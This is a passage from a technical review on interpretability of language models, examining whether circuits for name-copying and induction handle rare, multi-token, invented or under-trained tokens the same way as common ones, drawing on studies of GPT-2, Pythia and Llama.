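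Both word-based strategies can therefore satisfy the renaming equation, but only if the model can distinguish the words' vectors. If two names had nearly identical vectors, a lexical match could confuse them, though a positional signal could still separate them if they were far apart in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew each role's fillers from a fixed category, such as names for people and familiar foods and drinks for what they love, so their results don't show whether the balance between position and word identity would change if a letter or an object filled a role in place of a person.

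## Rare, multi-token and invented fillers

The tokenizer complicates testing a circuit on names that are new to the model, not just missing from the dataset. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text. Common names such as "Mary" become single tokens, while rare and invented names are split into several. Some single tokens are very rare, but few of them are names. It is therefore hard to make a filler less familiar without also changing its category, its length in tokens or how well the model can process it.

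### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Developers build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens almost never occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens in many models. In models with separate input and output tables, weight decay usually shrinks the input vector of a token that never occurs, so a very short vector suggests that the token was rare or absent in training. GPT-2 uses one table for both, and training pushes the vectors of absent tokens in roughly the same direction. For such models, Land and Bartolo measured how close each token's vector was to the average vector of tokens known to be unused.

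They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token failed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, 49 of 999 tokens failed, as did 14 of 993 in a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters and 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B. The result depends on the model as well as the token. The username "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the same tokenizer.

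Many of these tokens are poor substitutes for names. The failures in GPT-2 include "RandomRedditor" and "externalToEVA", which come from usernames and computer code. A category-general mechanism might fail on them even if they had been common in training.

The repetition test also can't separate reading a token from producing it. This matters in IOI, where the model has to recognize the giver's name when it recurs but only has to read, copy and output the receiver's name. Suppose the two people are called "Mary" and "RandomRedditor". Training teaches the model to give a very low score to a token that is never the right answer, so "Mary" will probably score higher in both roles, and accuracy will be 50%.

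The logits could still show an effect of the role, even though that looks like guessing. Suppose the right answer's logit is 9 above the wrong answer's when the right answer is "Mary", and 6 below when it is the rare token. The calculation for mixed prompts of names and letters then gives a role effect of 1.5 and a preference for "Mary" of 7.5. This role effect is smaller than the average gap of 3.56 on ordinary prompts.

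Using under-trained tokens for both names would remove the imbalance but could make the two people hard to tell apart, because such tokens have similar vectors. If only one name is an under-trained token, part of the circuit could still work. According to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), duplicate token heads output both the identity of the repeated name and its position. A badly trained vector might spoil the identity signal but leave the position signal usable, and GPT-2 small relies mainly on position.

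### Names in several pieces

IOI studies usually avoid names that span several tokens. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines the task with single-token names, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose IOI partly because a single-token answer is easy to score.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Marlowe" into "Mar" and "lowe", and "Marston" into "Mar" and "ston". The prompt is "When Marlowe and Marston went to the store, Marston gave a drink to", and the answer is "Marlowe". The usual score is the logit of the right name's first token minus the logit of the wrong name's first token. Both first tokens are "Mar", so the score is zero for every model.

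The analyst has to compare the whole names instead. The log-probability of "Marlowe" is

log P(Mar | prompt) + log P(lowe | prompt, Mar),

and the formula for "Marston" has the same first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

log P(lowe | prompt, Mar) − log P(ston | prompt, Mar),

which is the logit difference one token later, after the analyst has added "Mar" to the prompt.

Multi-token names also change what the circuit has to do. If both names start with the token "Mar", a duplicate token head at the "Mar" of the second "Marston" finds an earlier copy in each name, so the match doesn't identify which name is repeated. The next token, "ston", has only one earlier copy, so it does identify the name. But if the names were "Marston" and "Preston", with "ston" as the last token of both, only the first token would distinguish them. A mechanism that handles both cases has to compare whole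 words, or at least combine evidence from several tokens. Two of the three duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer, where they can compare only single tokens.

Copying is also harder. After the model has produced "Mar", an ordinary induction head attends to the tokens that followed "Mar" earlier. These are "lowe" once and "ston" twice, so literal copying favors the wrong person. The information that Marston is the giver therefore has to influence the choice at this position too, although the S-inhibition heads in the published circuit act at "to". These problems do not arise with names such as "Zel|da" and "O|mar", whose first tokens differ. The first-token score then measures the choice between the two people, and an induction head can supply the rest of the name.

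Names of different lengths also complicate the search for a circuit, because standard patching swaps activations between matching positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labeling spans of text by their role. In the year task, "war" and "Black Plague" each count as one span, the subject. The effect of an edge between two spans is the sum of the effects of all the edges between their tokens.

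This makes circuits comparable across fillers of different lengths, but it hides which part of a name matters. Positive and negative effects within a span can also cancel. Haklay and colleagues documented the same problem across positions in general. When they let effects of opposite sign cancel across positions in IOI prompts, 17.1% of GPT-2 small's top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% between different samples of data. For names like "Marlowe" and "Marston", analysts should therefore also inspect the effects token by token.

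### How models put words back together

Language models form whole-word representations. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that early and middle layers combine a word's tokens at its last token. They compared real multi-token words with nonwords made by shuffling tokens. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 89% accuracy from the last token's activation in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, but with only 61% accuracy from the second-to-last token's.

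Kaplan and colleagues also inserted the last token's activation into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. For 77.4% of multi-token words, the model wrote out the whole word when given the activation from at least one layer. For the other 22.6%, no layer worked. They suggest that these words may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary, although the method might also have failed to read out words that the model does represent.

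This step looks more like a lookup than anything in the published IOI circuit. For 85% of the words examined, an MLP wrote a vector promoting the whole word before the word became readable in the residual stream. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as retrieval from the MLP's weights. A model could therefore look up "Marlowe" when it processes the name, then apply a role-general rule to the result. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that information about the individual tokens fades in early layers at the last position of such words. Later heads that read from this position may therefore have access to the word but not its spelling.

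Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also suggest a control. They artificially split familiar single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and could recover the original word in at least one layer 93.2% of the time. An analyst could split "Mary" the same way. If a circuit works on the usual token but fails on the split version, the cause is the tokenization, because the name is equally familiar in both.

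### Separate heads for tokens and words

At least some models use different heads to copy a word whole and to copy it piece by piece. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. Their prompt contained random tokens followed by a multi-token phrase, then the same random tokens again, ending just before the phrase would repeat. They patched one head at a time from this prompt into a prompt with a different first half, and measured how much the head raised the probability of the phrase's second token. A head that does this before the first token has appeared probably carries the whole phrase. To find token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, they replaced the phrase with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

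The rankings of token heads and word-level heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, had little overlap. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Patching random sequences instead of words raised the probability of the second token at most a third as much, so concept heads don't copy just any two tokens in a row.

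In Llama-2-7B, ablating the top token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy lists of random tokens but left translation intact. Ablating the top concept heads impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either kind of head can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear-cut results in Pythia 6.9B.

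A familiar word therefore has a backup route that a nonsense string lacks. A model with a general copying mechanism may still copy "Marlowe" more reliably than an invented name, because the familiar name may benefit from both routes. Some heads scored well on both measures, so the division between the routes isn't absolute. Feucht and colleagues drew their random tokens from shuffled documents to avoid under-trained ones, so "nonsense" here means an unfamiliar sequence of familiar tokens.

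### Invented spellings and invented vectors

The tokenizer splits an invented name such as "Zorvat" into pieces that the model has seen many times, so only the combination is new. Recent models handle many invented words well. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash used context to sort invented verbs into two classes without error. With only 20 verbs per class, a model that fails on about 14% of such verbs could still get a perfect score. The score also doesn't show which circuit sorted the verbs.

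To remove stored information completely, a researcher can give the model a new token with an invented vector. The choice of vector largely determines what the test measures. According to *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), random vectors are so far from those of real nouns that comparing the probabilities of invented and real words is uninformative. Starting from the average noun vector makes the invented words too similar to one another. The paper instead uses the vector of a random rare noun with 10% noise added. But a model might then treat the new token as that noun and use what it has stored about it.

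*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) offers a better compromise. It tests whether models choose "a" or "an" before an invented word. In Llama 3.2, the 500 invented vectors were about as far from the center of the real words' vectors as the real words were (1.114 versus 1.111), but their average cosine similarity to the nearest real token was only 0.226, compared with 0.684 for real words. Almost all the vectors sampled near consonant-initial words led to "a", and most of those sampled near vowel-initial words led to "an". The models could evidently use information in vectors that matched no word in their vocabulary.

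The order of the steps also matters, because an explanation found before the new fillers are introduced can't be fitted to them. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) looks for the mechanisms behind number agreement using real nouns, and only then adds invented nouns such as "wug" to the model.

### An ability that fades during training

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about untrained vectors. It divides in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without any change to the weights, into two kinds. In-context learning is structural if the model still succeeds when random vectors replace the embeddings of one or more words, and conditional if the model succeeds only with the original embeddings. Structural in-context learning is close to role-generality, except that it covers only the positions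 tested.

Anand and colleagues first studied published checkpoints of BERT models. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so only their positions revealed which was which. They then used a classifier trained on real nouns and adjectives to read the category from the model's activations. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the model's training, then fell to chance by the end. The model may have stopped inferring the category from context, or the category may still have been present in a form that a classifier trained on real words could not detect.

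A second test avoids that problem by using the model's own answers. The model completes "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and the score measures how strongly its output favors Z over Y. Y and Z are always ordinary letters. To test unseen tokens, only X is replaced with a random vector, so the model never has to output the unseen token. In Pythia 1.4B, performance with unseen tokens rose early in training and then fell below chance, while performance with ordinary letters became nearly perfect. GPT-2 large scored 0.933 with letters and 0.02 with unseen tokens.

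Guessing between Y and Z would give a score of 0.5, so a score of 0.02 means the model consistently ranked Y, the word that followed "All X are" the first time, above Z. Literal copying would produce this error, so the model may have matched the unseen token to its earlier occurrence, even though it could not use the token in the syllogism.

Anand and colleagues restored the ability in GPT-2 large by training it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia sentences while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. After each step, they reset the embedding table to its original values. The score on unseen tokens rose from 0.02 to 0.927, and the score with letters barely changed. The same amount of ordinary training on Wikipedia left the score on unseen tokens well below chance.

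The additional training used ordinary sentences, not logic exercises, and GPT-2 large could already complete the syllogism with letters. Most likely, the model already had a suitable rule and learned to tolerate unreadable input. But the training changed weights throughout the network, so it could also have changed the rule.

In small models trained from scratch, Anand and colleagues preserved the ability to use context by regularly resetting the embeddings. Any information stored about a word soon disappeared, so the models had to rely on context, but they also couldn't learn useful facts about common words. Resetting the embeddings only early in training let the models use memorized information for common words and context for rare or unseen ones. When word frequencies were very uneven, this raised accuracy on the rarest words from near zero to nearly perfect. Stronger weight decay did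 not help.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) had already reported that ordinary in-context learning can fade with long training. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, structural in-context learning disappeared even where conditional in-context learning remained. A fully trained model might therefore apply a rule to every ordinary word and still fail on a random vector. Trained embeddings lie far from random ones, so this failure alone doesn't mean the model has a separate entry for each word.

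### Words, numbers and punctuation as symbols

Switching from one familiar kind of token to another can also cause trouble. In *Your Context Is Not an Array*, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) fine-tuned models to read a whole sequence of bits and then go through it again, writing for each bit whether the number of ones up to that point was odd or even. The models failed on sequences longer than those in training because they lost track of which bit came next. Ebrahimi and colleagues then placed a random English word before each bit and the same word before that bit's answer. With these words added, BLOOMZ-560M trained on sequences of 10 to 20 bits and solved sequences of up to 60.

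The words serve only as markers, so any set of distinct tokens should work equally well, but Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a model trained with word markers performed worse when tested with whole numbers instead. They had drawn new words from a large pool for every training problem, which should have encouraged a general matching rule. They conclude that the model's use of the markers still depends on which tokens they are.

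The drop was only partial, since the published plot of accuracy begins at 0.7. It also doesn't prove that the model had memorized individual markers. Numbers are a different category from English words, and the bits were written as 0 and 1, so the model could have confused markers with data. In another experiment with numbered markers, Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this confusion by writing the bits as "a" and "b", but they don't report doing so here. A test with English words held out of fine-tuning would show whether unfamiliar markers reduce accuracy without a change of category.

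In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models written rules for invented languages but no examples. In one translation task, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. A second task used mainly numbers and punctuation, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

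All five systems did better than random strings on the first task. On the second, the answers from Qwen with written reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and some matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Stronger models exist as of 2026, so these scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

GPT-4o's use of unusual symbols depended on the role the prompt gave them, not just on their appearing in it. When a prompt listed rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary story, those pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a language and asked for a story in that language, the share was 57%.

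The sharp drop on the second translation task is harder to interpret because that task had about 17 constraints, compared with 15 in the first, and stranger symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues also noticed that the order of difficulty across their tasks roughly matched how finely tokenizers split the expected answers. This comparison used one sample answer per task, so it is only suggestive. Still, the models may have had trouble reading and writing the symbols rather than applying the rules.

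### Checks after a failure

An analyst can test whether a model is able to repeat a filler by adapting a method from Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*. They gave Pythia models a short story in which Mary reads a list of three nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The score is

1 − (loss on the second reading / loss on the first),

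where the loss is −log P of each noun. Models with more than 31 million parameters scored close to 100%. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, the loss changed by less than 10%, so the improvement was due to the repetition and not just to having more text to go on.

The analyst should test the unfamiliar filler in each position in the list, because later nouns are easier once the repetition is obvious. The 70-million-parameter model scored 62% on the first noun and 95% on the last. If a filler has several tokens, the analyst should add up the losses on all of them.

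A separate test can check reading without requiring the model to output the filler. For instance, after "Zorvat likes tea. Omar likes milk. Zorvat likes", the answer is a familiar word. Together, the two tests narrow down the cause of a failure on IOI:

| Finds the familiar answer | Repeats the filler | Likely reason for the failure on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model can't read the filler |
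| Yes | No | It can read the filler but not produce it |
| Yes | Yes | The rule, or a step in it, doesn't cover this filler |

A token's embedding provides further evidence of whether it was well trained, but a normal length doesn't prove that it was. In GPT-2, the embedding's distance from those of unused tokens is a better measure. Even in models with separate input and output embedding tables, the meaning of a short vector depends on how the developers applied weight decay. Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens in Pythia have input vectors that are short but not near zero, because weight decay there affects only the tokens that occur in each batch.

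If the input seems to be the problem, an analyst can try to repair it without changing the model. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes fixing under-trained tokens in frozen models by tokenizing the affected text differently. To test a circuit, an analyst could also replace the early-layer activation at each occurrence of the filler with that of a familiar name. If the model then chooses the right person, the later steps of the rule were intact, and the failure came from reading the filler.

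As with any held-out filler, the analyst also needs to check whether the circuit and the model fail on the same prompts. Even if they do, that doesn't show where the failure begins. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested the IOI circuit. If those MLPs fail to combine "Mar" and "lowe" into a name, the circuit and the full model receive the same unusable input, and the circuit can look faithful even though both give the wrong answer.

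## Whether copying gets worse as tokens get rarer

Tens of thousands of tokens fall between a name like "Mary" and an untrained token in how often they appear in training. A copying mechanism that doesn't depend on the filler should copy them all equally well. If accuracy instead declines as tokens get rarer, the model might be relying on something it has stored about each token.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was less accurate at arithmetic with numbers that were rarer in its training data. With two worked examples in the prompt, its multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the tested numbers than for the least frequent tenth. They made no causal claim, because other differences between the numbers could have contributed.

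Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, looked for the same pattern in copying, which requires no arithmetic or factual knowledge.

### Copying random sequences

Niu and colleagues' main task was literal sequence copying. Each prompt contains a random prefix, a target token, a random gap and then the prefix again, and the model has to predict the target. For example, "lamp river seven cloud paper north lamp river seven" should continue with "cloud". They ran 1,000 prompts per setting and counted an answer as right only if the target was the model's top prediction.

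They tested four Llama 3 models and ten Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI released the Pythia models together with their training data and many checkpoints saved during training. For the first experiments, the tokens were common words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Ten-token prefix, ten-token gap | One-token prefix, one-token gap |
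|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 51.8% | 4.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 99.3% | 38.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 98.7% | 48.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 99.9% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 82.0% |

With the longer prefix, every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was nearly perfect. The models can't have done this by recalling sequences from training, since even a list of 1,000 words allows 10³³ different sequences of ten prefix tokens and a target. But a model could still have learned separately how to copy each word, as with the random sequences that Olsson and colleagues used.

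With a one-token prefix, the prompt contains only the "A, B, ..., A" pattern that defines induction heads, and even the 12B model failed on 38% of these prompts when they were made of common words. A single repeated word is weak evidence that the text is repeating, so a model with a perfectly general copying mechanism might still rank another continuation first.

### The tokenizer index as a stand-in for frequency

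Counting every token in a web-scale corpus takes a lot of compute, and Meta has not released Llama's training data. Niu and colleagues therefore estimated a token's frequency from its index, which is its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first and records the merges in order (*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, 2024), so tokens with higher indices tend to be rarer. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) also treats merge order as mostly determined by overall frequency in the text used to build the tokenizer.

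For individual tokens, the index is a rough guide to frequency. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, trained tokenizers on eight collections of text, including Japanese web pages and computer code. The overall relationship between index and frequency was similar in all of them, but tokens with similar indices varied widely in frequency. Only 53.1% of the sampled tokens lay close to any of the three trend lines that best covered the data. *Token-Native Storage* (2026) notes that a common token can have index 40,000 while a rare one has index 400.

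Part of the mismatch comes from later merges. For example, a tokenizer might first build "Massachus" and then merge it with "etts". "Massachus" keeps its lower index, but the finished tokenizer almost never uses it because the longer token replaces it. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a way of counting that includes a token's occurrences inside longer tokens, which a count of the final tokens misses. Niu and colleagues also acknowledge that the text used to train the tokenizer may differ from the model's training data.

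### The decline and its other possible causes

Niu and colleagues divided Pythia's vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 indices and built copying prompts from one range at a time, with a ten-token prefix and a ten-token gap. Accuracy tended to fall as the index rose. The correlation was −0.70 for the 1.4B model and −0.76 for the 12B model, and was negative and statistically significant at every model size.

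A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls with the index, not how far it falls. An even decline across the ranges would give a correlation of −1 whether accuracy fell from 99% to 97% or from 99% to 19%. The figures also compare averages for whole ranges, so they don't show how well the index predicts the result for a single token.

All the larger Pythia models did better on the Brown words than on any index range, including the first. That range contains single characters and the earliest merges, so it should include many of the most common tokens. Frequency alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. Whole words may be easier to copy than characters and fragments.

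Later ranges can also differ from earlier ones in their mix of fragments, capital letters and scripts. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, only 26,863 of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens are standalone words in unaccented Latin letters, and rarer tokens tend to be longer and capitalized more often. When they used actual counts from the training data and matched lowercase words for length, Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B scored at least 92.9% in every frequency band tested, but the comparison left out the rarest words.

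Pythia 160M scored only 48.5% in Niu and colleagues' experiment with Brown words, with a prefix and gap of the same lengths. The choice of tokens probably explains some of the difference, but the model version could matter too. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on data with duplicates removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the other because it had copied better in early tests.

The index can be misleading in the Llama models. Accuracy declined over the first 100,000 tokens as it had in Pythia, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.94, then dropped sharply at index 100,000. Llama's vocabulary switches there to 28,000 additional non-English tokens, so the language changes, often along with the script, and the numbering no longer continues the original merge order. These changes could explain the drop, but so could a lookup table that ran out of entries.

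Frequency can still have an effect under better controls, at least in other tasks. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones when the words are common or rare. After exact matching for the number of tokens, accuracy was still 2.7 percentage points lower on average with the rarest words, though the matching kept only 20.7% of the sentence pairs.

### When copying appears in training

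*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, used their checkpoints to study how the effects of word frequency change during training. Niu and colleagues did the same for copying. Up to step 512, the 12B model copied correctly on at most 0.8% of prompts, and these successes were in the most frequent token ranges. At step 1,000 it could copy some sequences, again mainly those made of frequent tokens. The differences between frequency ranges shrank from step 2,000 to step 4,000 but did not disappear.

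The larger models all followed this pattern. The gap between the first and last ranges was widest around step 1,000, then narrowed to a stable level above zero. The correlation between index and accuracy weakened from about −0.95 to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000.

Given this timing, tokens probably share at least part of the copying mechanism. If the model had a completely separate entry for each token and learned it only from that token's occurrences, a token 100 times rarer would take 100 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Copying that began at step 1,000 for common tokens would then begin around step 100,000 for the rarer ones, but the rarer ranges had caught up considerably by step 4,000.

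Tokens could still have separate entries in another part of the copying mechanism. Pythia processed about 2.1 million tokens per training step, so a token that makes up one in a million of them would have appeared about 2,100 times by step 1,000. The model might have learned the entries for rare tokens by then, with copying limited only by a shared operation it had not yet learned.

Niu and colleagues also checked whether changes inside the 12B model matched this timeline. They split its unembedding into 5,120 directions and measured how much each contributed to the score of the right answer. The strongest direction's contribution peaked around step 1,000, when the frequency gap was widest, and the number of strong directions peaked around step 20,000, when the correlation leveled off. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't identify a circuit or show how one treats particular tokens.

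Niu and colleagues argue that neither more training nor larger models will close the gap, because it stopped narrowing and was similar across model sizes. This describes Pythia reasonably well but is a weaker prediction about other models. If part of the gap comes from fragments and unusual scripts, that part isn't caused by token frequency.

### Neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training data but "does not amount to the implementation of an independent symbolic algorithm". Success on random sequences strongly supports the first claim. They base the second on the effect of token frequency and on how accuracy changes with the task setup.

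In one variation, they inserted different random tokens into the two copies of the pattern but kept the same token directly before the target, so an induction head could still match that token and copy the next one. With ten inserted tokens, Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the model had to work out from examples which word of a four-word list to repeat. Its accuracy was 77.8% for the first word and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% and 29.7% for the second and third.

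These results are evidence against a rule that works in every layout, but not for lookup over seen fillers, because the words were equally familiar in the easy and hard versions. The model had more trouble finding some roles than others, as it would if its signal for position were imprecise.

The frequency effect is more directly relevant to the fillers. Niu and colleagues present it as refuting Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction works whatever the tokens are. It is evidence against the strong version of that claim, that the full model copies every token equally well. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by whether they raise the right token's logit, and a head could do this for every token while the full model sometimes ranked another token first.

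### One rule with clearer and noisier inputs

A general rule will also make more errors if its inputs are harder to tell apart. Take an attention head that compares the current token with a record at each earlier position, using the same calculation for every token. If all vectors have length 1, the matching position gets the score λ. If the n other positions hold tokens whose similarity to the current one is c, each of them gets λc. The share of attention on the right position is then

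e^λ / (e^λ + n·e^(λc)).

With λ = 8 and 30 other positions, the results are:

| Similarity between tokens | Attention on the right position |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 98% |
| 0.50 | 65% |
| 0.78 | 16% |

In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Lazić and colleagues measured the lowest similarities for ordinary tokens and the highest for unused ones. If rare tokens fall in between, copying will become less accurate as tokens get rarer, even though the head has no entry for any particular token.

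Strictly speaking, a model fails the renaming test if its answers get worse when rare tokens replace common ones. But that decline alone can't show whether the model has trouble reading the tokens, applying the rule or producing the answer.

Varying the frequency of one role at a time would narrow down the cause. Niu and colleagues drew the prefix, target and gap from the same frequency range, so the model had to both recognize rare tokens and produce one. An analyst could instead pair rare prefixes with common targets, and common prefixes with rare targets. A drop in accuracy only with rare targets would suggest a problem in copying or producing the token, while a drop only with rare prefixes would suggest a problem in matching.

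### Patterns that would point to a lookup

If a model copies using a lookup table, it should copy tokens it has never seen much worse than tokens it has seen a few times, even when both are equally easy to read. A fair test therefore needs unseen tokens that have clearly distinct vectors and that the model has been shown to read and repeat.

The wrong answers can also be informative. Suppose the prompt contains "Barack Tuesday" and later ends in "Barack", so the right continuation is "Tuesday":

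| Wrong answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Obama" | The model retrieved a stored association |
| Another word from the prompt | It attended to the wrong position |
| "Wednesday" | It found the right position but confused similar tokens |

Niu and colleagues' accuracy scores don't distinguish between the three errors. If most errors on rare tokens were of the first kind, they would support lookup much more strongly than the slope does. Even then, "Obama" would show only that a stored association had determined the output on that prompt. The model could still use a general rule whenever it copied correctly.

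Stored associations could also make performance improve as tokens get rarer. Common words have many strong associates, so they bring up more plausible wrong answers than rare words do. *FreqBLiMP* reports a possible example. When a relative clause containing a distracting noun came between subject and verb, all seven base models chose the right verb form more often with the rarest words than with common ones. The paper suggests that using rare words removes some of the misleading associations that common words bring. A flat frequency curve could therefore hide two effects that cancel, with rare tokens being harder to process but less likely to trigger a stored answer.

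## Whether rare and common fillers run through different circuits

If a model copies rare tokens less accurately than common ones, it may be using one circuit that works less well on rare tokens, or it may have separate circuits, such as stored associations for common words and a general copier for the rest. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which is true, so Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits separately on rarer and more common words, then tested each circuit on words that weren't used to find it.

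### Building the bands

Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in roughly 300 billion tokens instead of estimating frequency from the tokenizer index. They then divided the vocabulary into frequency bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, so the most common words in each band are about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. With equal widths in raw counts, more than 90% of the words would have fallen into the lowest band.

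| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Total occurrences at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.37 to 1.3 | 110,000 |
| Low | 1.3 to 4.5 | 390,000 |
| Medium | 4.5 to 15 | 1.3 million |
| High | 15 to 54 | 4.6 million |
| Very high | 54 to 186 | 16 million |

Even the rarest of these words occurred more than 100,000 times in the training data, so a lookup over seen fillers could have an entry for each one. The comparison can therefore show whether a word's frequency changes which circuit processes it, but not how the model processes words that were absent from its training data.

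To keep differences in length and capitalization from affecting the results, Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase whole words and gave each frequency band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. The very low band had only 97 lowercase words, too few to match, so they analyzed it separately. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

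The task was literal sequence copying. Each prompt contained a five-word prefix, a target, ten other words and the prefix again. These 16 distinct words all came from the same frequency band. The corrupt prompt replaced the second copy of the prefix with five other words from that band. If the replacements had come from another band, patching would have changed the words' frequency as well as removing the repetition.

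Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that starts with the whole model and applies resample ablation to one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if ablating it changes the output by less than a threshold, τ, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. They set τ for each model using only the control condition, then used the same value for every band so that differences in circuit size between bands could not come from differences in tuning.

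They ran the search three times for each condition in each model, using new prompts each time. With five conditions and five models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

### Signs of separate circuits

Differences in circuit size between frequency bands were not significant in any model after correction for multiple tests. In the four larger models, the circuits for the low band had more edges than those for the very high band. In Pythia 1.4B, the low-band circuits contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the very high band.

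Circuits from different bands also overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The difference was between 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points in every model, and its confidence interval always excluded zero. Frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC selects, but repeating the search has a much larger effect.

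Some of this instability may come from small samples. Each ACDC search used 64 prompts in Pythia 1.4B and 256 in Pythia 70M, where circuits from the same band shared 79.5% of their combined edges.

The strongest sign of specialization came from testing circuits on words from other bands. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the low and medium bands got 92.1% of prompts right on words from the high and very high bands, but accuracy was only 71.7% when circuits from the two higher bands were tested on words from the two lower ones.

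This gap of 20.4 percentage points is partly due to the difficulty of the prompts, since circuits found on rarer words also did worse on their own band. It is more informative to compare different circuits on the same test words:

| Test words | Full model | Circuit from the same band | Circuits from the other two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium bands | 96.5% | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| High and very high bands | 99.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

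Circuits found on common words did 11 points worse on rarer words than circuits found on those rarer words. But circuits found on rarer words did slightly better on common words than circuits found on common words. If the model had a separate mechanism for each group, both kinds of circuit should have done badly on the other group's words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the one-sided loss to circuit size, because the larger circuits for rarer words contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits for common ones. Comparing circuits of equal size from each frequency band would test this explanation.

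### Transfer efficiency

If the differences between circuits reflected separate mechanisms, the edges that distinguish one band's circuit should help mainly with that band's words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with a universal core, made up of the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. Their score is

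transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the added edges help equally in every condition, and 0 means they help only in the condition they came from. In Pythia 1.4B, the universal core alone was right 12.4% of the time. The added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.733 / 0.756, or 97%. Transfer efficiency was between 93% and 96% in the three middle-sized models and 81% in Pythia 70M.

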